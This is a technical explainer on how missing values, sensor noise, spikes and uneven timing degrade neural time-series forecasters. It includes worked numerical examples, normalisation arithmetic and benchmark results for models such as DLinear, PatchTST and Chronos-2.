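# Neural time-series forecasting with missing, noisy and unevenly timed data

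## What a neural forecaster expects, and how real data differ

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its recorded past, such as next week's electricity demand from last month's, or a patient's blood pressure this evening from the readings since admission. A neural forecaster is a neural network that learns to make such predictions from examples. Researchers design and rank these networks mostly on records in which every sensor delivered a correct value at every scheduled time. Real records usually have missing and wrong values, and their readings often come at uneven times.

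### The forecasting task

A forecaster receives an input window containing the last L values of each of C channels, where a channel is one variable in the series. The window ends at the forecast origin, and the model outputs the next H values of each channel, where H is the forecast horizon. With hourly data, L is commonly 96 or 336 steps and H is commonly 96.

An iterated forecaster predicts one step, appends the prediction to its input and repeats, so early errors affect later predictions. A direct forecaster outputs all H steps at once. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that direct forecasting suits long horizons better, and suspected that it explained much of early Transformer forecasters' lead over older methods.

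Training slides the window along the historical record. Each position gives one example, with L past values as the input and the next H values as the target. Training then adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower either the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (forecast − target)², or the mean absolute error (MAE), the average of |forecast − target|. An error of 10 counts 100 times as much as an error of 1 under MSE, but only 10 times as much under MAE. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends MAE for noisy data, though researchers report both.

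The survey defines time series data as points "gathered at regular time intervals", and the standard benchmark datasets fit this definition: 862 road sensors every hour, 321 electricity customers every hour, a German weather station every ten minutes, and exchange rates every day. The usual input is therefore an array of L rows, one per time step, and C columns, one per variable, with little else. It needs no column for time because the row number shows when each reading was taken. Every cell must contain a number because the network can only do arithmetic on numbers.

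### Model families

The simplest neural forecaster is a linear map, which multiplies the window by a table W of H × L weights, so each forecast step is a weighted sum of the past values. Zeng and colleagues found that such maps beat the much more complex Transformer forecasters of 2022 on nine benchmark datasets, often by a wide margin. One variant, DLinear, is still a standard baseline. It splits the window into a moving average and a remainder and gives each its own weights. Linear maps show the dependence on a grid most clearly, because the same weight always multiplies the value 24 rows before the origin, whatever hour that value comes from.

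Recurrent networks process the window one step at a time and update a hidden state, a vector that summarises everything so far. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each update. A standard GRU makes one update per row, whether the row represents a minute or a day.

Transformers use attention to compare every unit of the input with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of units. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reduces that computation by patching. Its model, PatchTST, handles each channel separately and divides the window of L values into patches, which are runs of P consecutive values, with a new patch starting every S steps. It first appends S copies of the last value to the window, so the number of patches is N = ⌊(L − P)/S⌋ + 2. With L = 336, P = 16 and S = 8, this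 gives 42 units instead of 336, and training time on the road-traffic dataset fell from 10,040 seconds to 464. Because of the padding, the final patch holds eight real values and eight copies of the last one, so the most recent reading fills nine of its sixteen places.

Mixer models don't use attention. *TSMixer* (2023) applies small fully connected networks alternately along the time axis and across the channels. *Mixing It Up* (2025) describes the time-mixing network as a map from one fixed-length vector to another, so it also needs a value at every time step.

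Many of these models also share a preprocessing step, instance normalisation, which rescales each window by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and undoes this on the forecast. The usual version is RevIN (reversible instance normalisation). Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, set it out as follows, with x the window, f the network, and α and β two learned numbers:

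x′ = α (x − μ)/σ + β

forecast = σ (f(x′) − β)/α + μ

They then removed the parts one at a time, using PatchTST on three public datasets and a synthetic one. Removing the learned α and β made practically no difference, but removing the rescaling did. On electricity customers and dates absent from training, with 168 hours of input and a 24-hour forecast, MSE was 0.93 with rescaling and 23.55 when a single mean and standard deviation from the training data were used for every window. On road traffic, rescaling made the forecasts slightly worse (7.30 against 6.51). Instance normalisation is therefore a good default, but it does not always help. It also lets one bad input value affect the entire forecast, because μ and σ are computed from all L values and used to scale every forecast step back.

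Foundation models are forecasters pretrained on many series that can forecast a new one without further training (zero-shot use). *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one from Amazon, a patch transformer with 120 million parameters that accepts up to 8,192 past steps and outputs a range of quantiles instead of a single value. Other foundation models include TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Moirai-2.0. The earlier technical report, also titled *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), explains that the model computes the mean and standard deviation without the missing values, then replaces the missing values with zeros and gives the network a marker for each cell showing whether its value is missing. The network also receives a time index, but the index counts steps, not minutes, so the model has no built-in way to represent uneven timing.

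### Missing values

The array of markers is called a mask, M. It has the same shape as the data, with 1 where a value exists and 0 where none does. *CoIFNet* (2025), a paper on forecasting from incomplete series, restates the task as using a network to map the window and its mask to the forecast. Without the mask, a zero that stands for "no reading" is identical to a true zero, which is an ordinary value for a thermometer or a rain gauge.

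The harm a gap does depends partly on its cause. The statistician Donald Rubin classified the causes in 1976, and *Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Imputation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions for time series. Here, Xᵒ stands for the observed values and Xᵐ for the missing ones.

- Missing completely at random: p(M | X) = p(M). The chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data, as when a radio link drops packets.
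- Missing at random, a rather misleading name: p(M | X) = p(M | Xᵒ). The chance depends on values that someone did record. A humidity sensor that cuts out whenever the logged temperature falls below freezing is an example.
- Missing not at random: p(M | X) = p(M | Xᵒ, Xᵐ). The chance depends on the unseen value itself. Floods wash away the river gauge that should have measured them.

A method can ignore why the packets or the humidity readings are missing and still learn correctly from the data that remain. This doesn't work for the river gauge, because the surviving record contains too few floods and any method that learns from it will underestimate them. Wang and colleagues consider this last mechanism often the most realistic, but only one of the 25 deep-learning methods for filling gaps that they tabulate is built for it.

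The length and spacing of the gaps also matter, and the missing rate (the share of expected values that were not observed) does not capture them. In a 96-hour window, a 25% rate can mean 24 scattered hours, nearly all with a reading in the hour before or after, or one full-day block whose middle is twelve hours from the nearest reading. Power, network or logger failures tend to produce blocks, often in every channel at once.

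The share of missing values varies widely between fields. In eleven real datasets, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BITS*, found rates from zero in computer-network traffic to 71% in American air-quality records and 86% in PhysioNet, a widely used collection of intensive-care data.

### Noise

A noisy record contains a value, but the value is wrong. Kinds of noise differ in how the error behaves over time. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulate the main kinds in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. Their strongest settings, measured in standard deviations of the channel, give a rough sense of the sizes involved.

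Random error is drawn anew at each step, with a spread of up to one standard deviation in their tests, and largely cancels over many readings. A spike affects only one step but can reach 7.5 standard deviations. Drift is at most 0.75 standard deviations but is harder to remove. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* describes it as a permanent offset that is correlated in time, so neighbouring readings share the error and averaging them does not remove it. A stuck sensor repeats either its last valid reading or a constant zero, which *A Quality Control Methodology for Heterogeneous Vehicular Data Streams* lists among common faults.

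The mask doesn't help with any of these, because it equals 1 throughout. A stuck sensor's repeated readings are effectively a block of missing data that nobody flagged, so even a forecaster that handles gaps very well will treat them as real measurements.

### Uneven timing

A series is regular if the interval between consecutive readings is constant and irregular if it varies. The mildest irregularity is jitter, in which readings due on the hour come a few minutes early or late. A model can in principle use the true times if the record keeps them, but if the logger rounds them to the nearest hour, the jitter becomes a small error in the values.

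Channels are often measured at different times and rates. An intensive-care monitor records heart rate continually, while the laboratory reports blood chemistry perhaps once a day, and the two rarely share a time stamp. Fitting them into one array means either averaging heart rate over the longer intervals between blood tests or leaving most of the blood chemistry cells empty.

Uneven sampling and missing values are separate problems. *PYRREGULAR* (2025) treats them as independent causes of irregularity, alongside raggedness, where series of unequal length need padding to fit one array. Data from Yan and colleagues support this distinction. They measure sampling irregularity in eleven datasets as the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Records from a computing cluster have the highest score, 4.11, with only 6% of values missing, while the air-quality data score 0.06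 with 71% missing.

In some records, the timing of measurements carries information. *Time-IMM* (2025), a collection of irregular datasets, separates series in which an event triggers the measurement from series in which delays and failures disrupt a planned schedule. Hospital records are the classic example of event-triggered measurement, because doctors order more tests for patients they worry about. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) counted days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical status, who have life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many such days as the healthy patients in class 1. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day at which a doctor orders a laboratory test predicts death, in some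 cases better than the result does. The review also describes how sampling times can mislead researchers, who first attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose to biology. Later work traced at least part of that rhythm to more intensive sampling of the sicker patients.

On an hourly grid, this kind of sampling produces missing values that are awkward to handle. A healthy patient's blood test is absent because nobody expected it to be abnormal, so the value is missing not at random. For the same reason, the mask itself has predictive value, and a method that fills the gap and discards the mask loses that information.

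### One record with all three defects

The record below is an invented example of a greenhouse where one sensor should report temperature every hour and another should report humidity every two hours. It follows the layout in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016), which lists a mask and time gaps alongside the values. Where neither sensor reported, the record gives the scheduled time.

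| Due (h) | Actual time t (h) | Temp. (°C) | Mask | Gap δ (h) | Humidity (%) | Mask | Gap δ (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 61 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 1 | 1.0 | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 58.0 | 1 | 1.2 | 60 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | – | 0 | 0.8 | – | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | – | 0 | 1.8 | 60 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 22.6 | 1 | 2.8 | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 22.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 60 | 1 | 2.1 |

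The time gap δ is the time since the channel's previous reading. Wang and colleagues define it as 0 in the first row. In any later row i, it equals t(i) − t(i−1) if the channel had a value in row i−1, and δ(i−1) + t(i) − t(i−1) if it did not. The gap therefore grows while readings are missing, and the temperature gap reaches 2.8 hours across the two-hour outage.

The 58.0 is a spike, but its mask is 1, the same as for a valid reading. The three humidity values of 60 may come from still air or from a stuck sensor, and it is impossible to tell which from the table. The missing rate also depends heavily on the choice of grid. The humidity sensor delivered every scheduled reading, but three of its seven cells on this hourly grid are empty, a missing rate of 43%. On a two-hour grid, the rate would be zero.

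### Corruption in training and corruption in use

A defect can affect a forecaster quite differently depending on whether it was present in the training data. If the training data were clean and faults appear only once the forecaster is in use, the network has had no chance to learn what a dead sensor looks like. Windmann and colleagues test this situation by training and selecting models on the data as given, then injecting faults only into the input windows of the test period and leaving the targets unchanged. A model's degradation ratio is its error on corrupted inputs divided by its error on clean ones, so a ratio of 2 means that the faults doubled the error.

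If the training data contain similar faults, the network can adapt to them. It may learn that a run of zeros means an outage, or come to rely less on a channel that is often wrong. This helps only while the faults stay similar. A network trained on data with single lost packets will handle day-long blackouts little better than one trained on clean data.

Corrupt training data cause a separate problem, though, because the same record supplies both inputs and targets. Missing targets do little direct damage because the mask can drop them from the loss, but wrong targets remain in it. If a sensible forecast for the third row of the table is 22 °C, the recorded 58 °C produces a squared error of 1,296, as much as 1,296 misses of one degree, and training under MSE will adjust the weights to reduce it. When the test data also contain such values, a model that correctly forecast 22 °C scores worse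 than one that overshot.

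## How missing values distort a forecast

Each missing value needs a placeholder before a network can process the series. The placeholder is usually zero, the channel's average or the last reading before the gap. Most models then treat it exactly like a measurement, normalising it, multiplying it by learned weights and often mixing it with other channels.

### The placeholder

*Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) showed that when missing values are replaced with zero, a network's output depends on how many are missing, because each zero adds nothing to the weighted sum. Suppose a layer adds up n inputs whose average value is μ, with weights that average w. The expected sum is nwμ if the input is complete, but (1 − p)nwμ if each value is missing with probability p. At a missing rate of 30%, the output is therefore 30% too small on average, and further linear layers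 don't correct it.

They also tested a recurrent network on PhysioNet's intensive-care records, removing examinations at random from one patient's record. The predicted probability of death rose with the number of examinations left. Sicker patients get more examinations, but this was the same patient throughout, so the number should have made no difference.

Filling a gap with the last reading keeps the values within a plausible range but creates a flat stretch like that of a stuck sensor. If a temperature sensor stops reporting from midnight to noon, the filled values just before noon are still the midnight temperature.

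### Shifted window statistics

Placeholders also change the mean and standard deviation that instance normalisation uses. Suppose the values in a window have mean m and variance v, and a random share p of them becomes zero. The mean falls to (1 − p)m. The average square falls to (1 − p)(v + m²), and subtracting the square of the new mean gives the new variance:

(1 − p)(v + m²) − (1 − p)²m² = (1 − p)v + p(1 − p)m²

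The first term is the variation among the remaining readings. The second comes from the jumps between readings and zeros and grows with the square of the window's level. With m = 10, v = 4 and p = 0.3, the variance is 2.8 + 21 = 23.8.

| | Complete window | 30% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 4.9 |
| A reading of 8 becomes | −1 | 0.20 |
| A reading of 10 becomes | 0 | 0.61 |
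| A reading of 12 becomes | 1 | 1.02 |
| A placeholder becomes | – | −1.43 |
| A network output of −1 becomes a forecast of | 8 | 2.1 |
| A network output of 0 becomes a forecast of | 10 | 7 |

The network receives the real variation at about two-fifths of its normal size, and the network's output is then scaled up by a factor of almost 2.5. Even when only 10% of values are missing, the standard deviation is 3.5 instead of 2.

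Some of this distortion cancels out because the model reverses the normalisation at the end. For a linear forecaster whose weights add up to s, the forecast is the weighted sum of the original window plus (1 − s) times the window mean (ignoring RevIN's learned α and β). If s = 1, the wrong mean and standard deviation have no effect, and only the placeholders in the weighted sum distort the forecast. In non-linear networks, the errors in the mean and standard deviation may not cancel.

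Filling missing values with the window's mean keeps the mean at 10 but lowers the standard deviation to 1.7, so normalisation enlarges the real variation by a fifth.

Many benchmarks are a milder test than this example because researchers first standardise the data with the training mean and standard deviation, a step that Berthelier and colleagues describe as common practice. Zero then stands for the training average. In a standardised window with m = 0 and v = 1, replacing 30% of the values with zeros leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the standard deviation only to 0.84. However, instance normalisation is meant for windows far from the training average, where zeros still distort the statistics. With m = 2 and v = 0.25, the same share of zeros doubles the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0.

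The obvious correction is to compute both statistics from observed values only. *Existence Precedes Value* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 31 datasets with natural gaps. Removing the correction from the paper's own model raised MAE from 0.303 to 0.367 on series with more than 40% missing, though MSE hardly changed. Adding it to other models did not help in the plain forecasting test. On the same series, MAE rose slightly for DLinear (0.369 to 0.387) and for iTransformer, which treats each channel as one attention unit (0.348 to 0.358). OLinear became much worse, but it worsened about as much on complete series, where the mask makes no difference. The correction is sound in principle, but a model trained on zero-filled windows may already have learned to compensate.

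### Weights, patches and attention

In a linear forecaster, filling gaps with placeholders directly changes the forecast by the sum of wᵢ(cᵢ − xᵢ) over the missing steps, where wᵢ is the weight on step i, cᵢ is the placeholder and xᵢ is the true value. If the placeholder is the average, some of the errors cᵢ − xᵢ are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Zeros in uncentred data are all wrong in the same direction, and their errors add up if the weights have the same sign. The effect also depends on the size of the weights on the missing steps. The largest weights are usually on the latest readings and on those exactly a day or a week before the target.

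In a patch model, a single placeholder affects its whole patch, because the network turns each patch into one vector. If gaps are scattered at random with missing rate p, a patch of P values is complete with probability (1 − p)^P. For P = 16, that is 19% at a missing rate of 10% and 0.3% at 30%. A block with the same number of missing values corrupts the patches it covers but leaves most others intact. PatchTST is especially sensitive to a missing value at the end of the window, because it pads the window by repeating the last value. If that value is missing, the placeholder fills more than half of the final patch.

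Attention then computes a weighted average over the patches, with weights that add up to 1. Patches that contain only zeros differ from one another only in position, and unless the model masks them out, they take weight away from real data. If 12 of 42 patches contain only zeros and all patches score equally, those 12 receive 29% of the weight.

### Spread to other channels

When a model shares information across channels, a gap in one sensor's data can distort the forecasts for others. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in three networks of highway traffic detectors. Its forecaster turns each sensor's window into a vector, pools all the vectors into one summary and adds this summary to every channel. When a sensor fails, the monitoring system replaces its readings with a training statistic,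 typically the average, and the forecaster pools the resulting vector with the rest.

In one test, some sensors were switched off for the whole input window, and only forecasts for the sensors that kept working were scored. With every sensor on, pooling reduced the error on one network, PEMS03, by 42.9% compared with forecasting each sensor separately. With half the sensors off, pooling increased the error by 7.4%. This change of 50.3 percentage points was the largest loss among the three networks, and the smallest was 10.2 points.

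When the failed sensors' vectors were then replaced with estimates from the working sensors, the advantage on PEMS03 was 42.0%. A check with the trained weights held fixed indicated that the gain came from this replacement, not just from training with masked sensors. Since the same readings were missing in both cases, most of the damage must have come from the placeholders rather than the lost information.

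### The position of the gap

Even with a perfect placeholder rule, a gap removes information, and the effect on the forecast depends on where the gap lies. Take an hourly series in which readings one hour apart have a correlation of 0.95, and each further hour multiplies the correlation by 0.95. The best linear forecast one hour ahead uses only the latest reading, and its expected squared error is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 of the series' variance. If the last twelve readings are missing, the latest available reading is 13 hours before the target, and the error rises to 1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74. If twelve earlier readings are missing instead, the error stays at 0.10 because the forecast still has the latest reading.

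A block of missing values next to the forecast origin usually does more harm than scattered gaps because it makes the latest available reading older. When 25% of readings are missing at scattered points, the latest available one is on average only a third of a step older than it would be with no gaps. The harm from a block is greatest in the first forecast steps. In one series, losing the last twelve readings raises the error of a 24-hour forecast only from 0.91 to 0.98. A strong daily cycle also reduces the harm, because yesterday's reading at the same hour is still useful.

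*Wind energy forecasting with missing values within a fully conditional specification framework* (2022) reports that, with 20% of the values missing in scattered gaps, one model that relied on filled-in values did worse one step ahead than simply repeating the latest value. The paper attributes this to errors in the filled-in values.

Old readings can add very little to a forecast. *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a family of foundation models, includes a test that keeps only the latest 64 input points, as if a block gap covered everything older. On a dataset of COVID deaths, the model t0-alpha's forecasts were 22% better with those 64 points than with all 182. But when 75% of the points were missing at random, its error on the same dataset was 6.5 times as high as with complete input.

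### Different missing rates in training and use

Gaps can also distort forecasts of the hourly series when they appear only after training. Suppose the data are centred, gaps are filled with zeros, and a linear model forecasts the next hour from the last two readings. Trained on complete data, the model gives the latest reading a weight of 0.95 and the one before it a weight of 0. If half of all readings then go missing at random, the model forecasts the series average whenever the latest reading is missing, even if the earlier one is available. Its error rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

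A model trained with half the readings missing learns weights of 0.67 and 0.58, so either reading can substitute for the other. Its error at that missing rate is 0.42. On complete data, the two weights together are too large, so the forecasts overshoot and the error is 0.21, twice that of the model trained on complete data. A fixed set of weights can suit only one missing rate, which is why researchers build models for varying rates.

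Hu and colleagues measured the effect of training and testing with different missing rates on five complete datasets with artificial gaps. They used a version of PatchTST that normalises with observed values only. Its MAE was 0.562 when it was trained and tested with 50% scattered gaps, and 0.612, 9% higher, when it was trained with 10% and tested with 50%. Their full model, which also learns from the pattern of past gaps, did worse than the simpler version when the rate changed.

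The missing rate can change sharply in practice. In one online-retail dataset, it rises from 0.15% in the training period to 94% in the test period.

### Missing targets

The targets used in training have gaps too. The standard solution is a masked loss, which averages the error over observed targets only:

loss = Σ Mₜ(ŷₜ − yₜ)² / Σ Mₜ

Here ŷₜ is the forecast, yₜ the target and Mₜ the mask, so a missing target adds nothing to either sum. If the loss instead counts missing targets as zeros, the model learns to forecast too low. For example, if 30% of targets are missing and the observed readings average 10, the forecast that minimises MSE is 7. The forecast that minimises MAE is the median of all the targets, zeros included, which is about 8.9 if the observed readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. This median falls to zero once more than half the targets are missing.

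Missing values stored as zeros can also distort test scores. *When, Not How Much* (2026), an evaluation of foundation models on sparse events, reports that most of the zero labels in its web-traffic data are actually missing page-view counts. A model that predicts zero at those points gets credit for a correct forecast, even though the true count is unknown.

*$t_0$* averages the masked loss within each channel first and then across channels, so a channel with ten observed targets counts as much as one with a thousand. A single average over all observed targets would give more weight to the densely measured channels.

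### Measured damage

*From Observations to States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested DLinear and PatchTST on ETTh1, a standard dataset of hourly load and temperature readings from an electricity transformer. The models received 720 past hours with some values missing at random. The table gives the MSE averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 hours, with the degradation ratio in brackets.

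| Missing rate | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4275 | 0.4366 |
| 10% | 0.4453 (1.04) | 0.4490 (1.03) |
| 20% | 0.4713 (1.10) | 0.4698 (1.08) |
| 30% | 0.5125 (1.20) | 0.5044 (1.16) |

Forecast error rises faster as more values go missing. For DLinear, going from 0% to 10% missing adds 0.018 to the MSE, while going from 20% to 30% adds 0.041. DLinear is more accurate than PatchTST on complete data but less accurate once at least 20% of values are missing, so choosing a model by its results on complete data would lead to the wrong choice for a record with that many gaps. The paper doesn't state which placeholder filled the gaps, so its figures are hard to compare with those from other tests.

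Yang and colleagues also propose a training method that they say degrades more gracefully. It lowers the error at every missing rate, but the degradation ratios at 30% missing are 1.20 for DLinear and 1.14 for PatchTST, nearly the same as without it. The method therefore mostly improves general accuracy, not robustness to gaps.

*$t_0$* compares scattered gaps with blocks of missing values on twelve forecasting tasks, with data ranging from 15-minute to monthly. It uses three foundation models that accept missing values without a separate filling step. The table shows CRPS, which scores a predicted distribution against the actual outcome, relative to each model's score on unmodified input.

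| Pattern | Model | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Scattered | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

Chronos-2 held up best, partly because it forecast the series in a dataset together and could use one series to make up for gaps in another. Scattered gaps did more harm than blocks of missing values in every comparison, which the developers had not expected. They attribute the difference to patching. t0-alpha uses patches of 32 steps, and when 10% of values are missing at scattered points, only 3% of patches are complete.

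This is consistent with the argument about the forecast origin, because the paper doesn't report how close the blocks were to the origin. If a single block of 250 steps falls at random in a window of 1,000, only one of its 751 possible positions covers the last step.

In other tests, blocks were more harmful than scattered gaps. In the five-dataset experiment of Hu and colleagues, the same PatchTST version had an MSE of 1.146 with 50% scattered gaps and 2.316 with periodic blocks at the same rate. Part of the difference may come from training, because periodic blocks can hide the same hours of every cycle from the masked loss, while the test scores all hours. Blocks also did more harm in the examples plotted in *CoIFNet*, though these are only a few selected windows. With 30% scattered gaps, iTransformer still followed the general trend, but with 30% in blocks it lost the pattern after long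 gaps. The results suggest that predicting the damage requires knowing where the gaps fall and what data the model was trained on, as well as the missing rate and the shape of the gaps.

The effect of missing values also depends on what other data the model receives. *TSSM* (2026) describes a weather-station model that lost only 4.3% of its accuracy on average when 20% to 80% of recent observations were missing. But the model also uses records from at least a year earlier, which the researchers left complete.

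### What random masking leaves untested

Most degradation curves come from random masking, in which researchers delete values from a series regardless of their time, channel or magnitude. *Rethinking Patch Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Semantic Structured Partitioning* (2026), for example, replaces up to 30% of inputs with zeros in this way. *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) also tests missing blocks and whole missing columns, at rates of up to 70%, and most of the models it compares become significantly worse as the rate rises. Scattered masks almost never produce a long outage at the forecast origin, or one that affects every channel at once.

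Experiments that delete values at random also never produce values missing not at random, like the floods that the river gauge failed to record. Random deletion leaves the average of the observed values roughly unchanged, so normalising with observed values appears to solve the problem completely. But consider a case where the sensor in the earlier example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, cuts out whenever the true value exceeds 12. If the readings are normally distributed, only 16% are missing, but the rest have a mean of 9.4 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The statistics are wrong even though the mask is correct. The masked loss never includes a target above 12, so the model also learns to forecast too low. A test score based only on observed targets will not reveal this bias, because the same high values are missing from the test data.

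## How noise and outliers distort a forecast

As with gaps, how much harm noise does depends on whether the training data contained it too. A simple series shows how large the difference is.

### Noise in use and noise in training

Take a series with mean 0 and variance 1 in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + shock

The shocks have variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is also the lowest expected squared error any one-step forecast can reach. The sensor records x(t) + e(t), where e is independent measurement noise with variance 0.25, so a typical measurement error is half a standard deviation of the series. All errors below compare the forecast with the true next value, not with the sensor's next reading.

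Suppose a forecaster learned the correct coefficient, 0.9, from clean data, and the sensor became noisy only afterwards. The forecast is now 0.9(x + e), which misses the true value by the shock minus 0.9e. Since the shock and the noise are independent, their variances add up:

0.19 + 0.9² × 0.25 = 0.39

The error has doubled, although the model describes the series perfectly. Zhang and Yi (2020) derive this result in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* and extend it to longer horizons, where the noise matters less. Ten steps ahead, the noise adds only 0.03 to the unavoidable error, which has grown to 0.88.

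If the training data are equally noisy, least squares gives a smaller coefficient. It divides the covariance of successive readings by the variance of the reading used as input. Noise leaves the covariance at 0.9, because errors at different times are unrelated, but it raises the variance to 1.25, so the coefficient is 0.9/1.25 = 0.72. Statisticians call this attenuation, and *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives the general factor as signal variance divided by signal plus noise variance, here 0.8.

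For any coefficient b, the expected squared error on noisy inputs is 0.19 + (0.9 − b)² + 0.25b². On clean inputs, the last term disappears. The table also includes a forecaster that was trained on noisy data and uses the last two readings.

| Training data | Weights, latest reading first | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Noisy | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
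| Noisy, two readings | 0.53, 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The coefficient 0.72 describes the series incorrectly, but it is the best weight for a single noisy reading. When the inputs are clean, using it raises the error by 17%. The two one-reading models perform equally well at a noise variance of 0.11, so training on noisy data helps here only if the noise in use is at least about half as strong as in training. Robustness generally involves this kind of trade-off, because a model that relies less on its inputs also makes less use of the good ones.

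The degradation ratio can hide the noise-trained model's higher error on clean data. The ratio falls from 2.1 for the clean-trained model to 1.6 for the noise-trained one, partly because of that higher error.

Attenuation does more harm in an iterated forecaster, which applies the shrunken coefficient again at every step. Five steps ahead, a direct forecaster would learn the best weight on the noisy reading, 0.9⁵/1.25 = 0.47, but the iterated one uses 0.72⁵ = 0.19. The iterated forecaster's error is 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the direct forecaster and 0.74 for an iterated forecaster that uses the unshrunken 0.9.

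Noise is often proportional to the reading, in which case even a small percentage error can have a large effect. By Zhang and Yi's formula for this case, a 5% error on a series with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has a variance of about 0.25, which shrinks the coefficient to 0.72, as in the example.

### From one weight to a whole network

For a linear forecaster with many weights, noise changes the forecast by the sum of wᵢeᵢ. If the errors are independent, average zero and have variance s², they add this to the expected squared error:

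s² × Σ wᵢ²

Repeating the latest value puts a weight of 1 on one reading and adds s² to the error. Averaging the last 24 readings adds only s²/24, and downsampling models that pool neighbouring values benefit in the same way. Extending the latest trend, 2x(t) − x(t−1), adds 5s². Two forecasters with the same accuracy on clean data can therefore differ greatly on noisy data. Training on noisy inputs minimises the clean error plus this added error, so it favours many small weights over a few large ones, as in the last row of the table.

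In a non-linear network, the weight on each input changes from window to window. For small errors, the rule still holds approximately with the forecast's sensitivity to each input (the gradient with respect to that input) in place of wᵢ. The same noise can therefore be harmless on a quiet night but distort the forecast just before the morning peak.

Noise can also shift the average forecast of a non-linear network. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If a unit's true input is zero and the noise reaching it is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the unit outputs about 0.4s on average, because only the positive errors get through. *Debiasing Continuous-time Nonlinear Autoregressions* (2025) describes a similar effect on estimated model parameters. Units whose output levels off, such as the gates of a GRU, however, limit the effect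 of one huge reading.

### Noise in the targets

Independent noise with mean zero in the targets raises the training MSE by its variance, whatever the network forecasts. It therefore doesn't change which forecast is best, and with unlimited data it wouldn't make the network's forecasts less accurate.

With limited data, the network also overfits, meaning it fits the particular errors in its training targets. For a linear forecaster with p weights per forecast step and n training examples, overfitting adds roughly s²p/n to the error on new data, where s² is the noise variance. With 336 weights, that is 3% of the noise variance for 10,000 examples and 17% for 2,000. A large network can overfit much more and reproduce nearly every training target, including its noise.

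The effect of noise is clear in a series of pure noise, because the best forecast is the mean. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 15 trained forecasters on such a series in *SynTSBench*. Forecasting the mean gave an MSE of 0.99, and 14 of the models came within 10% of that. N-HiTS, which builds its forecast at several time resolutions, had an MSE of 1.69, so it was forecasting patterns that did not exist. Its training schedule differed from that of the other models, which may partly explain its higher error.

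*DropoutTS* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts learning where the data are noisiest. It estimates the noise in each training sample and randomly switches off more of the network's units for noisier samples.

### Spikes

Occasional spikes can have the same variance as ordinary noise and still call for a different response. Suppose 1% of the readings in the example are wrong by five standard deviations, in either direction, and the rest are exact. The noise variance is still 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so least squares again gives a coefficient of 0.72 and an average error of 0.35 on noisy inputs. But the smaller coefficient now makes 99% of forecasts slightly worse to limit the error in the other 1%, where a spike still moves the forecast by 3.6 standard deviations.

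A model that recognised every spike and replaced it with the previous reading would have an average error of 0.192, almost as low as with clean data. With Gaussian noise, no forecaster can get below 0.30, however long its window. Spikes are therefore much easier to remove than ordinary noise, although they are very harmful to a model that treats every reading alike. Spikes in the targets have a large effect under MSE, which is why robust losses are used.

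A spike also distorts instance normalisation. Suppose a window holds 96 hourly greenhouse temperatures with a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the sensor records one reading of 22 °C as 58 °C. The mean rises only to 22.4 °C, but the standard deviation more than doubles, to 4.2 °C. A normal reading of 24 °C then becomes 0.39 instead of 1, and a network output of 1 converts back to 26.5 °C instead of 24 °C. As with placeholders, these errors can cancel in a linear model but may not in a non-linear one. They last until the spike leaves the window four days later, when the forecast may jump.

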